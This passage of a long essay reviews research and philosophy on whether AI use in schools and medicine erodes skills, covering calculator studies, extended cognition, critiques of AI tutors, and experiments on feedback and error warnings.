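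People don't miss most of the skills that machines have replaced. Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, mentions sending telegrams in dots and dashes, scrubbing laundry by hand and setting a Model T's ignition timing by ear. Losing a skill can even open an occupation to more people. At a Boston bakery in the 1970s, the Greek bakers judged the bread by smell and sight, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. Twenty years later, a much more varied group of men and women did the work on touch screens, though they knew less about bread and were paid less.

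In *No, AI won't deskill students*, the blogger carlolc argues that AI won't deprive students of skills they need. If AI is bad at a task, students who rely on it will get bad marks, which gives them a reason to learn the skill. If AI is good at the task, they no longer need the skill. Students might still pass without a skill they need, but carlolc blames this on poor marking, which let students through without understanding long before AI.

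This argument is weak because it treats each task separately, as if an exercise could teach only the skill it uses. A student may never need to write another essay on the causes of the First World War but still need what writing the first one taught. One of the blog's readers replied that people still benefit from lifting heavy weights even though a machine can do it. carlolc accepts that some skills have value apart from need and sets those aside, but the reader's point also applies to need, since lifting weights makes people better at carrying their shopping.

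carlolc has an answer, which is that judging work and producing it are separate skills. Many good football coaches were mediocre players, and an editor can see what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one. Students could therefore learn to judge AI's work by judging it and being corrected. That may be true, but coaches have usually played a lot of football, even if not very well. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert who validates work they may be unable to do themselves, and warn that AI so far seems to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to acquire that judgment. And in the experiment with programmers, the people who had worked without AI were furthest ahead at finding errors, which is the skill a supervisor of AI would need most.

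The case for automation is strongest when someone other than the person who enjoys the skill is worse off without the machine. A patient gains nothing from a doctor's pride in working alone. Appiah cites a study of pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection rates in colonoscopy by about 20%. If those figures hold in ordinary practice, a doctor who refuses the AI will miss some growths that it would have helped find. Similarly, a client is worse off when a lawyer bills for ten hours of reading that a machine could do better in a minute.

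The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What do students lose when they stop writing?* reports that technology executives regard keeping AI out of writing classes as a kind of educational malpractice. They say that writing is already the leading use of AI at work and that chatbots write more fluently than most people. Jenny Maxwell, who runs the education business at the company that makes Grammarly, argues that teachers who withhold AI are telling students that their coursework is irrelevant to the job market. Students who have disabilities or are still learning English may also lose the most from a ban. A chatbot can transcribe speech for someone who can't type, or privately correct a clumsy draft.

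Maxwell could be right about what employers want even though her company sells writing software to schools. She concedes that students must write well enough to know which of the AI's suggestions to accept. So even on the industry's view, students need some writing skill, and the disagreement is over how much they need and how they should learn it. The job-market argument supports teaching students to use AI at some point before they graduate, but a particular class could still ban it.

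Steve Graham, an educational psychologist who studies writing, goes to the other extreme in the same article and says that people lose something whenever they hand any part of the writing process to AI. The cover-letter experiment counts against this, since people who practised with an AI rewriting tool later wrote better letters on their own than people who had practised alone.

carlolc would make offloading the default and ask anyone who wants to protect a skill to prove that it is worth protecting. For adults this seems reasonable, because they can usually change their minds and start practising again. For children it's riskier. By the time anyone could prove that a skill mattered, a whole year group might have left school without it, and Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that schools ought not to use entire generations of children as experimental subjects.

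### What happened with calculators?

Supporters of AI in schools often point to the pocket calculator, which alarmed parents and teachers in the 1970s but is now common in schools. The extensive research on calculators is mostly reassuring.

*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 research reports. When teachers used calculators alongside traditional lessons, the average student got better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was Grade 4 (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. This could be because many children that age are just learning long multiplication and division, but one bad result among many grades could also be due to chance.

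An update, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), covered 53 later studies. Students who had used calculators in lessons did better on tests that allowed them. On tests without calculators, the paper-and-pencil skills of weaker students and of average high school students improved, while other groups calculated no better or worse. Students of all ages got better at solving problems. There was too little data to say whether the skills lasted or carried over to new kinds of problems, a gap that newer research on chatbots largely shares.

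In England, *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviewed international research on teaching maths to children aged 9 to 14. Tes quotes its conclusion that "calculator use does not in general hinder students' skills in arithmetic". According to the summary in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, the evidence suggests that primary pupils shouldn't use calculators every day and that secondary pupils should have freer access. When teachers combine calculators with mental methods, pupils improve at arithmetic and tend to use the calculator less, but more sensibly.

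The time argument has less support. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a review of 34 early studies, found benefits for calculation but minimal evidence that students understood mathematical concepts better. Ellington's results for problem solving are more encouraging. Still, dropping long division frees four weeks without ensuring that the school uses them for anything useful.

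Schools in these studies also kept teaching arithmetic. Children still learned their tables, usually before they got a calculator, and teachers set plenty of work without one. The precedent therefore supports using a machine in a course that still teaches the skill, but it can't show what would have happened if schools had stopped teaching it.

A chatbot can also work out what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to the pupil. Suppose a train covers 150 kilometres in two and a half hours, and a pupil has to find how long it takes to cover 210. With a calculator, she still has to see that she should divide 150 by 2.5 to get the speed, then divide 210 by the result. The calculator does the division, but the problem was supposed to teach her to work out what to divide. With a chatbot, she can paste in the question and copy "3.5 hours" without learning that she needs to find the speed. The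 Turkish students usually asked "What is the answer?", a question they could not have put to a calculator.

Chatbots are also less reliable than calculators, although in school maths this difference has nearly disappeared. The more important difference is that chatbots can do work in many subjects. A child who relies too much on a calculator may become weak at arithmetic, but she still has to think in history and English lessons, where a calculator doesn't help.

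In one respect, the comparison favours chatbots. A pupil who gets a wrong answer on a calculator learns only that it doesn't match the one in the book, while a chatbot can check her working and explain where she went wrong. If pupils use chatbots that way, the results may be better than the calculator precedent suggests.

### Spelling, first drafts and scans

The same output can be equally good no matter who asked for it, but the other kinds of value depend on the people involved, such as a student who is learning or a patient who needs somebody to catch a mistake. So whether AI should write first drafts depends on whose drafts they are and what they are for.

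Grzankowski gives spelling as an example of a task to hand over. The point of his academic work is clear and rigorous philosophy, and correct spelling is only a means to that, so he lets the software fix it. The usual objections have little force here, because he learned to spell long ago, his readers don't admire him for it, and he remains answerable for the paper. He does have to check the result, since a spellchecker won't flag "casual" where a philosopher meant "causal", but this takes knowledge of philosophy more than skill at spelling.

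A seven-year-old, unlike Grzankowski, is still learning how letters stand for sounds, and if software corrects every word as she types, she may get little practice at it. In a spelling bee, spelling words unaided is the whole activity. But a dyslexic philosophy student who has practised spelling for years with little improvement has an even better reason than Grzankowski to use the software.

It is harder to say whether a machine should write a student's first draft. In The Walrus' *Will ChatGPT Kill the Student Essay?*, Irina Dumitrescu notes that teachers don't assign ten-page essays on the Peace of Westphalia to add to the world's supply. To write a draft, a student has to decide what matters, what to leave out and how one point leads to another, and she may find that she doesn't believe what she set out to say. Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that writing, like programming, reveals deep holes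 in one's knowledge. A student who starts with a chatbot's draft can still revise it, but its fluent paragraphs won't show her what she failed to understand.

This account of what drafting can do is persuasive, but it comes mainly from people who write for a living, and they may get more out of drafting than a tired undergraduate does. In the Middlebury experiment, students who had ChatGPT do the work wrote about as well a week later as students who had never had it, so skipping one draft evidently did little harm. The harm could be much greater if students skipped every draft for three years, but the experiment didn't test that.

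The same student loses nothing important if AI drafts her email to the housing office. Appiah describes a neuroscientist who uses language models for the routine parts of grant proposals and spends the time saved on research. He already knows what he wants to say, and he doesn't mind if his grant-writing gets worse. Dumitrescu concedes that a machine could also do a lot of professional writing, such as press releases and product descriptions. A trainee in a press office might still need to write some press releases herself, since she will later have to tell good ones from bad.

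Whether a machine should write an essay also depends on what the teacher wants from it. If the essay is only a way to find out whether students read the book, a ten-minute conversation would do as well, and nothing is lost by skipping the draft. If the course is supposed to teach students to build an argument, they do most of that learning by writing the draft themselves.

When a doctor reads a scan, the output matters far more than in the other two cases. The patient wants to know whether there is a tumour, and doesn't care whether looking for it improved the radiologist's patience or attention. If the AI is better than the radiologist, or the two together are better than either alone, there is a strong presumption in favour of using it.

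However, relying on the AI may change how good the doctor is. Appiah says the gain in colonoscopy makes AI worthwhile even if doctors become "fractionally less sharp", but that depends on how large the fraction is. If AI raises detection by 20%, a fall of about 17% in what doctors would find on their own would cancel the gain, provided the decline carries over to their work with AI. In the Polish clinics, detection without AI fell by 21% in relative terms, though the AI may not have caused that fall. These figures don't justify switching the AI off, but they give hospitals a reason to keep measuring how well doctors detect without it.

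It is usually sensible for an experienced radiologist to use the AI and stay willing to overrule it. A trainee also needs practice judging scans herself, because in ten years she may have to notice that the system has started to miss things. She could write down her opinion of each scan before seeing the AI's result. Patients would still get the AI's help, and any disagreement would be a useful warning, but each scan would take longer, and a busy department may not have the time.

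Without AI, a scan at a rural clinic with no radiologist may go unread for three weeks, and a patient could die waiting. The clinic has no skill in reading scans to lose. Someone should still be answerable for the result, perhaps a doctor at a distant hospital who has tested the system and reviews its doubtful cases, but the need for oversight is hardly a reason to reject the AI.

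## What is education for if AI can do the work?

A doctor reads a scan because a patient needs the result, but schoolwork is meant to benefit the student who does it, and people disagree about what that benefit is.

The educational theorist Gert Biesta gives education three purposes. Qualification equips people with knowledge and skills for work and other parts of life. Socialisation brings them into existing traditions and communities. Subjectification, as Biesta calls it, is becoming a person who judges and acts independently. These purposes can conflict. A year of drilling may help students pass an exam while teaching them that their opinions don't matter. AI can also help with one purpose and harm another.

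### Jobs, certificates and facts

Many governments and parents see school mainly as preparation for work. In the 1960s the economists Theodore Schultz and Gary Becker analysed education as an investment in "human capital", the skills that make people productive. Schools can still prepare students for work as AI changes which skills employers want, just as they stopped teaching shorthand when offices no longer needed it. But a habit of deferring to AI prepares students poorly even for jobs that consist of using AI, because an employer can get a chatbot's answers without an employee who only passes them on.

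Employers also use education to identify able applicants. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a degree could serve this purpose even if students learned nothing from it. Suppose graduates earn $100,000 more over their careers, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing $60,000 for an able student and $140,000 for a weaker one. Only the able student gets the degree, so employers can use it to identify her. Now suppose AI halves the effort for everyone. The equivalent losses fall to $30,000 and $70,000, so both students get degrees, and employers can no longer use a degree to tell the students apart.

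AI can therefore defeat certification wherever students do assessed work unsupervised, whether or not they believe the output they hand in. Certification is the easiest aim to restore, because supervised exams again make the degree hard for weaker students to earn. But in Spence's model a degree signals ability just as well when the course is useless, so restoring certification does not by itself improve learning.

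Deferring to AI does less damage to the aim of passing on knowledge. A student who accepts a true answer and remembers it has learned a fact, much as she would from a textbook. But she has little reason to remember something she can ask again. E. D. Hirsch argued in *Cultural Literacy* (1987) that people need to remember a stock of facts, because writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. In a 1988 experiment by Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie, pupils read a passage about part of a baseball game. Weak readers who knew a lot about baseball remembered more of the passage than strong readers who knew little. A chatbot can explain a word that puzzles a reader, but she may not notice that the writer has left something out.

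### Understanding and thinking for oneself

Other philosophers value understanding more than knowledge. In *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard (2018) writes that understanding a mathematical principle means grasping why it is true and being able to use it. Students can't gain this understanding just by accepting answers, though an AI's explanations may help, as they seem to have done for the Middlebury students.

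Catherine Elgin, another philosopher who thinks education should aim at understanding, points out that understanding often depends on models that aren't strictly true. Physics students, for example, learn about a gas whose molecules take up no space. A student who simply believes what she reads about this gas has learned something false. To understand the model, she has to know when it stops working. So deferring to a source can prevent understanding even when there is nothing wrong with the source.

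Harvey Siegel argues in *Educating Reason* (1988) that education should produce critical thinkers, people who are "appropriately moved by reasons". They need both the ability to assess reasons and the disposition to do so. Habitual deference to AI defeats this aim because it replaces that disposition. Occasional deference is compatible with the aim. For example, a student who asks a chatbot for the date of a treaty because she has found it reliable on dates is responding to a reason.

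John Dewey's *Democracy and Education* (1916) treats democracy as a way of living together as well as a way of choosing governments. In his account, people in a democracy share their experience and adjust their plans to one another, and schools prepare children for this by having them work on common problems. Voters who consult a chatbot may be better informed than voters who consult nobody. But pupils who each get the answer privately from a chatbot have no need to argue it out, which is the practice Dewey wanted them to have. Someone who supports a policy only because a chatbot recommended it also gives her opponents no argument to answer.

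Pritchard and Jason Baehr think education should above all develop intellectual virtues, which are settled traits of good thinking such as curiosity, carefulness, open-mindedness and humility. Pritchard distinguishes these from skills, which don't require a love of truth. A prosecutor who argues brilliantly for the guilt of someone he thinks is innocent has great skill but lacks that motive. People can also be too careful, by obsessing over trivial details, but their eyesight can't be too good. Virtues also determine how people use their skills, including which questions they bother to ask.

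Someone who habitually accepts AI output isn't being careful, so the habit defeats this aim too. But refusing to believe anything one hasn't checked would also be a vice, and humility sometimes means taking the word of a better-informed source.

Deference therefore does most harm to Biesta's third purpose. Schools could easily overlook this, because exams mostly measure the first.

### What if the chatbot is always there?

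If pupils will have a chatbot for the rest of their lives, it may seem as pointless to care what they can do without one as to make a short-sighted pupil sit an exam without her glasses.

This objection seems to be supported by extended cognition, a well-known philosophical theory that tools outside the head can be parts of a person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers (1998) defend the theory in *The Extended Mind*. In their main example, two people are going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he looked it up.

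They don't count every useful object as part of the mind. Otto's notebook meets four conditions, and a chatbot meets only some of them.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person relies on it constantly | Yes | For some students |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Yes, with a charged phone and a signal |
| The person accepts the information automatically | Yes | Only for uncritical users |
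| The person accepted the information before and stored it for that reason | Yes | Usually no |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary. But without it, a student with a phone might already believe the date of every battle her chatbot could name, including battles she has never heard of.

The third condition is reasonable for a notebook in one's own handwriting but awkward for a chatbot, because it means the chatbot becomes part of a student's mind only if she accepts its answers without question. If that is right, teachers have little reason to encourage students to make chatbots part of their thinking.

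These conditions are about beliefs, but Clark and Chalmers also argue that a tool can be part of a thinking process. That seems more plausible for a student who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot about her draft. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose the term "midtended" for such cases, which they place between work that a person steers entirely from within and thinking that extends into outside tools.

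Clark has defended thinking with technology for decades. *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) argues that humans by nature combine their brains with whatever tools they find, so the unaided mind that critics want to protect was never the norm. By that reasoning, thinking with a chatbot is no less human than thinking with a pencil. But Clark doesn't claim that anything connected to a thinking system becomes part of it. For *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark built a chatbot called Digital Andy that searched 58 of Clark's publications for relevant passages before answering questions. They concluded that this outside store didn't make Digital Andy an extended system.

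Pritchard doubts even the original example. Otto experiences his notebook as something he consults, while Inga just remembers. Typing a question into a chatbot is more like consulting another person.

The theory that tools can be part of the mind may matter less for schools than it seems. A more cautious theory holds that tools influence thinking without being part of it, and Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*, cites arguments that no observation could distinguish the two. Under either theory, a student who can't write an essay without her phone depends on it. If the chatbot is part of her mind, that dependence is no less worrying, because the company that runs the chatbot can change part of her mind with an overnight update.

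The objection that a tool will always be available is strongest when the tool leaves the judgment to the user. Glasses help a student see the page, but she still has to read it. A chatbot may tell her what the page means, and having it always at hand doesn't help her know whether it is right. A defender of extended cognition could say that she and her phone understand the page together, but it's hard to see what she contributes to that understanding if she can't explain the answer or ask a sensible next question.

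### Pritchard's two answers

If education aims to improve what students can do unaided, then their dependence on tools looks like failure. But students will live with those tools, and a school that ignores the tools prepares them badly. Pritchard addressed this problem before chatbots were common, and Cassinadri calls it the technology-education tension.

Pritchard's *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education* uses an example from British schools to show why the aim of education might reasonably change. Until 1971, Britain divided the pound into 20 shillings and the shilling into 12 pence. Shoppers had to work out without a pocket calculator that seven items at one shilling and ninepence each cost twelve shillings and threepence. Decimal money and calculators then made such sums easier or unnecessary, so schools could demand less mental arithmetic without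 lowering their standards.

Pritchard's first answer relies on extended cognition, the idea that a tool can be part of a person's thinking. Teachers often describe their help as scaffolding, which they remove once a pupil can manage alone. Builders also use scaffolding to put up a bridge, which still joins the two sides after the scaffolding comes down. Similarly, a teacher can show a child what multiplication is and then train her to use a calculator for difficult cases. After the training ends, the calculator remains part of how she does arithmetic, and Pritchard thinks her correct answers are still her own achievement. If the school wants this ability, an exam that allows the calculator may be the best test of it.

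The child in this example learns basic arithmetic before she gets the calculator. Pritchard's argument, like the calculator studies, therefore gives little support for using the tool instead of learning the skill.

The second, more ambitious answer is that education is for teaching intellectual virtues. Pritchard imagines "neuromedia", a technology so well integrated with the brain that the number of Saturn's moons comes to mind as if remembered. Schools would no longer need to teach most facts, or perhaps foreign languages, but they would still have to teach these virtues because nobody can hand them over to a device.

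Pritchard compares Sherlock Holmes with Dr Watson, who sees the same room but learns much less from it. Neuromedia could give Watson the eyesight of an eagle, but it couldn't make him observant, because an observant person wants to find the truth and looks for the details that matter. Holmes would use the same device as one more instrument, like his magnifying glass.

This is a persuasive account of virtue, but it protects the aim from AI partly by definition. Pritchard says that belonging to a person's unextended character is part of what these traits are, so nothing a machine does could count as having them for that person. Yet a chatbot might list the five details that matter from a photograph of the room, which would give Watson much of what Holmes gets from being observant.

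If schools teach intellectual virtue only for the sake of such results, better AI weakens the case for teaching it. Pritchard's main reply is that intellectual virtue is part of a good human life whether or not it is useful. That is easy to accept about curiosity but harder about, say, thoroughness in checking footnotes. Pritchard also argues on practical grounds that virtuous people will be careful how much they rely on technology and will cope better when it fails.

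People may not have such general traits. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty in one situation poorly predicted honesty in another. If carefulness is similar, a student who learns to check her results in chemistry may still accept a chatbot's answers about mortgages without checking them.

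### Can someone be careful without knowing anything?

Intellectual virtues may also depend on the basic skills that AI replaces. Pritchard helped run a project that taught philosophy to prisoners through recorded course materials and group discussions. At first the prisoners struggled to put their reasoning into words, dismissed other people's opinions and quickly gave up on hard problems. Pritchard reports that they improved markedly in all three respects within a couple of months, but says they had only moved closer to intellectual virtue by mastering skills it requires. One of those skills is putting reasoning into words, which a chatbot can do for anyone who finds it difficult.

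Holmes also needed knowledge. In the stories, he had studied the ashes of 140 kinds of tobacco. Someone equally curious who knew nothing about tobacco could tell from the ash only that somebody had been smoking.

Virtue needs some skill and some knowledge, though often it doesn't matter much which skill or which knowledge. A student can learn to be careful through long division, carpentry or translating Latin, so a school that drops one of these can use another. Reading and giving reasons are harder to replace because nearly every kind of inquiry uses them.

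Pritchard's second answer therefore holds up for a tool such as a calculator, which replaces a few skills. It is weaker for a chatbot, which can do the assignments in most subjects. A student who used it for all of them might leave school without ever having to be careful about anything. But a chatbot can't take a student's place in a discussion like the prisoners', at least in person.

### Cassinadri on ChatGPT

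Cassinadri shares Pritchard's aim of developing intellectual character but rejects extended cognition as a general solution. Philosophers disagree about when a tool becomes part of someone's thinking. Even if they agreed, a teacher might not be able to tell when this happens in a classroom, and many uses of ChatGPT probably wouldn't qualify. A tool that extends one ability can also stunt another.

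Cassinadri prefers to ask what a tool does in a particular task, using three categories from the philosopher Marco Fasoli. With satellite navigation, for example:

- A driver who could find the way but blindly follows the instructions is using it as a substitute.
- A driver who combines the instructions with her own memory of the route is using it as a complement.
- For a driver who couldn't find the way alone, it has become "constitutive", meaning that the task depends on it.

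Cassinadri suggests that people may lose abilities by moving through these uses, from complement to substitute to dependence. This hypothesis is plausible, and it would explain why people don't notice the loss. A driver who follows navigation instructions out of laziness behaves the same way as one who would be lost without them, and the difference shows only when the device stops working.

A chatbot can replace one part of a student's thinking in an assignment while exercising another. If it generates ten examples of natural selection and she has to explain which are wrong, she doesn't search for examples herself but still exercises her understanding of the concept. Cassinadri calls this a cognitive trade-off. Teachers should ask which ability the tool might weaken, whether that matters for these students, and whether what they gain is worth more.

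These are better questions than whether to ban ChatGPT, but a teacher would still need a way to weigh the losses against the gains. Cassinadri leaves that problem to psychologists, educators and philosophers working together, and offers only Pritchard's view that virtues matter most. The paper also discusses GPT-3.5, and some of the exercises Cassinadri suggests depend on the chatbot's frequent mistakes. Cassinadri expects these mistakes to become rarer and suggests that students could then compare perfect answers with imperfect ones.

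### A tutor that asks questions

If virtues depend on skills, AI might help by teaching those skills. Pritchard imagines a search engine that shows people what good inquirers asked next, so that they don't stop at the first answer. The Q-Tutor, a proposed chatbot for primary schools, would have three modes. In one, it would ask a child a series of questions, such as what a colour is and how the world would look without any. In another, the child would ask the questions, and the Q-Tutor would answer while keeping her on the subject. In the third, it would tell stories to suit her interests, so a child who likes spiders might hear about one that invents new webs.

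The Q-Tutor is modelled on a psychotherapist rather than on Socrates, who tended to lead people to the answer he already had in mind. ELIZA was also modelled on a psychotherapist, and it kept people talking without understanding what they said. A long and lively conversation with the Q-Tutor would therefore be poor evidence that its questions were good.

Cao and colleagues found that holding back the answer doesn't always teach more than giving it. That doesn't rule out the Q-Tutor, because it would teach children to ask questions, not just use questions to teach them something else. But even if it worked, it would have taught the skill of asking questions, while curiosity requires asking them when no program is prompting you. A good trial would switch the Q-Tutor off and see what the children asked a month later.

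### Should AI do the teaching?

Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady, philosophers at Monash University, would keep AI out of university teaching, except in classes on how to use it. *Bullshit universities* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) combines a claim about AI output with several claims about education.

Sparrow and Flenady say that what chatbots produce is, strictly speaking, meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that chatbots don't care about the truth. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a small child walks into a room, announces that the house is on fire and starts playing with her teddy bear. She doesn't know what she is saying, because anyone who did would be inclined to run. Words get their meaning partly from the actions they commit a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't act because they aren't responsible agents, so the sentences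 they produce have no content.

The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A system that announces a fire, unlocks the doors and calls the fire brigade does what the child failed to do. Sparrow and Flenady would say that this isn't action in their sense, because nobody can hold the system responsible. But the child's mistake was to carry on playing, whether or not anyone could blame her for it. Sparrow and Flenady also accept that reliable output can justify a belief, which is enough for a student to learn facts from it.

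Other critics object to the word "bullshit" itself. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that this rhetoric undermines attempts to reduce the harm AI does in education and obscures the opportunities it offers. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* accuses Flenady and Sparrow of romanticising the universities of the past and forgetting that people have learned from tools, such as books, for centuries. Sparrow and Flenady reply that a book's author chooses the words and takes responsibility for them. Authorship matters for a work of history, but it matters less for multiplication tables, which most pupils learn without knowing who wrote them.

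Their claims about education are stronger, and most don't depend on the theory of meaning. Students learn to argue or perform surgery partly by watching people who can do it, practising, and getting their criticism. They also learn from a teacher's example what it is to care about getting something right. And they gain confidence in their own judgment when other people take it seriously enough to disagree. If one machine sets an essay, another writes it and a third marks it, nobody has taken the student's opinion seriously, even if the machines make no mistakes.

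In *Cut the bullshit*, Flenady and Sparrow add the practical objection that a university that offers an AI tutor and tells students to check its answers makes beginners responsible for claims they can't yet assess. Nobody would accept this from a human tutor. The objection weakens somewhat as AI tutors become more accurate, but a university that trusts its tutor could itself take responsibility for the tutor's mistakes.

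Many supporters of AI in education say it will assist teachers, not replace them. Sparrow and Flenady think this is naive, because employers tend to replace people once a machine is cheaper, and teachers who rarely find mistakes in AI marking will stop checking it. Larger classes and standardised assignments have already made teaching easier to automate. This is a forecast about how institutions will spend their money, and it could be wrong. Calculators didn't replace maths teachers, though unlike chatbots they can't give lessons.

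The best reply to Sparrow and Flenady is that they compare AI with an education few students get. A student in a lecture hall with 400 others may never speak to the lecturer, let alone have the lecturer disagree with her. Sparrow and Flenady admit that universities often fall short of the standard they set for AI, and would rather spend money on smaller classes than on AI. Their prediction that AI will teach significantly worse can also be tested, and the AI tutor in Kestin and colleagues' physics study did very well. However, that result concerns Biesta's first purpose of education, and Sparrow and Flenady's best arguments concern the other two.

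They find it harder to say what to do for people who have no university within reach, and call it an open question whether an inferior education is better than none. They suggest free textbooks, local investment and correspondence courses, which need no computer or reliable electricity. A student with a phone could also ask an AI tutor about a textbook paragraph she doesn't understand. She would be worse off only if her government bought the tutor instead of hiring a teacher it could have afforded.

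## What can schools do to keep students able to judge AI output?

Suppose an AI tutor tells a student that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. If she knows that Australia has winter while Europe has summer, she can see that the explanation must be wrong. If she doesn't, telling her to check the answer carefully won't help much, because nothing in it gives her a reason to look it up.

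Checking an answer usually takes some knowledge of the subject, and a student who gets all her answers from AI may never acquire it.

### Does critical thinking depend on knowing the subject?

The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham argues in *Critical Thinking* that thinking, unlike riding a bicycle, isn't a skill people can learn once and then apply to anything. If a teacher keeps telling students to look at an issue from several perspectives, they will remember the advice, but those who know little about the issue won't know what the other perspectives are.

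Good thinking also differs from subject to subject. In an example MindShift gives from Willingham's later work, historians ask who wrote a document and whether other sources corroborate it, while scientists care less about who wrote a paper than about its method. Willingham would teach such skills explicitly within each subject.

Paul Kirschner, an educational psychologist, takes a similar view. In 2006 he, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that beginners learn little by exploring problems with minimal guidance, because people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. Experts manage better because they recognise patterns they have met before. By that reasoning, finding the flaw in a chatbot's chemistry answer requires expertise that a beginner doesn't have.

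American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* describes an experiment in which students who had learned principles of critical thinking judged psychology evidence better than students who had learned about memory. Willingham finds this unsurprising, because the students had practised a strategy for one type of problem and were then tested on that type. Research on whether such training helps with new kinds of problem is less encouraging.

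Schools need to teach critical thinking as well as facts. Students need knowledge to check a claim, but having it doesn't mean they will check. The history students who accepted a map with India in Europe knew enough geography to reject it. In 2008 Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 117 studies of critical-thinking instruction and found an average gain in critical thinking of about a third of a standard deviation. Courses that taught the principles of critical thinking explicitly alongside a subject did best, and courses that taught only the subject did worst.

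This suggests that a general course in "AI literacy" can teach students how a chatbot produces text, that a false answer may sound confident, and which kinds of question chatbots handle badly. That last lesson could have helped the people who trusted AI about obscure film details. But the course can't teach students to notice that a chatbot has confused two kinds of cell division. Chalkbeat (2026) complains that a training session for teachers backed by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI largely left out the connection between critical thinking and the content of maths, history and science lessons.

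A history teacher could instead give the class a chatbot's account of a war they have just studied and ask them to correct it. This doesn't require an extra course, and it also tests their knowledge of the history. As chatbots improve, though, the teacher will more often have to add the mistakes herself.

### Lateral reading

Nobody can know every subject, so students also need a way to check claims they can't judge for themselves, such as the one professional fact-checkers use. When fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar website, they leave it almost at once and open new tabs to find out what other sources say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who study how people judge online information, call this lateral reading.

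One study tested 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, participants compared articles from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half the historians and a fifth of the students did. Unlike the fact-checkers, the historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its layout, references and official-sounding name.

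Schools can teach the method fairly quickly. In a 2022 study by Wineburg and colleagues, 271 American high school students had six 50-minute lessons on it in their government course. They improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in similar classes without the lessons. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so the teachers or students may have differed in other ways.

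Lateral readers still defer to a source, but they choose it more carefully. That makes lateral reading a good remedy for deferring too readily, even for people who know little about the subject.

Lateral reading works less well for a chatbot's answer than for a website. The answer often has no single author or organisation to investigate, so the student has to pick out a claim and search for that. The search results may begin with another AI summary, or include several pages that all copied the same source, as with the hot-dog champion. Lateral reading can confirm the date of a treaty, but it is little help in deciding whether an argument about the treaty makes sense.

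### Showing people what they hand over

Students who could do the work themselves may still ask AI to do it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested two ways of discouraging this. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then do six more without help. One group practised without AI. The others had an assistant that offered guidance but gave the full answer only when asked.

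Some of those with the assistant got feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the AI, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. Others got a reward for taking less help. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group got both.

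| Group | Asked for the full answer | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% of problems | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback cut the odds of asking for the full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (1.51). Averaged across the groups, the differences look smaller. People with feedback asked for the answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for those without it, and got about 66% of the test right, compared with 60%.

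Both effects only just reached statistical significance. Maier and colleagues had predicted the direction of each effect, so they used a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in that direction only. With the more common two-sided test, both results would have narrowly missed the usual threshold.

The reward had no clear effect on either outcome. It did make people use the assistant less, but they may have given up useful hints as well as answers. The points were also worth no money.

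With feedback, people who had used the AI assistant scored about the same as those who had practised without AI. Assistant users who got no feedback scored only three points lower than people without AI, which could easily be chance, so there was little harm for feedback to repair. Maier and colleagues suspect that having to ask for the answer discouraged people from doing so. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked, whereas most people in Liu and colleagues' similar experiment used the AI mainly to get answers. If Maier and colleagues are right, making students ask for answers may have some of the same benefit as feedback.

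People were tested right after the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts or whether they would still read the feedback after seeing it many times. Another limitation is that the remedy is meant to build competence by having people do more of the work, and it doesn't help them decide whether to believe the assistant.

### Warnings

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested in three experiments whether such warnings work. Participants with no medical training diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue showed more dark or more light cells. An AI system suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, all with the same mixture of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

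In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The first group misclassified 13% of the misleading samples, the second 20% and the third 29%. Emphasising errors seems to work better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance.

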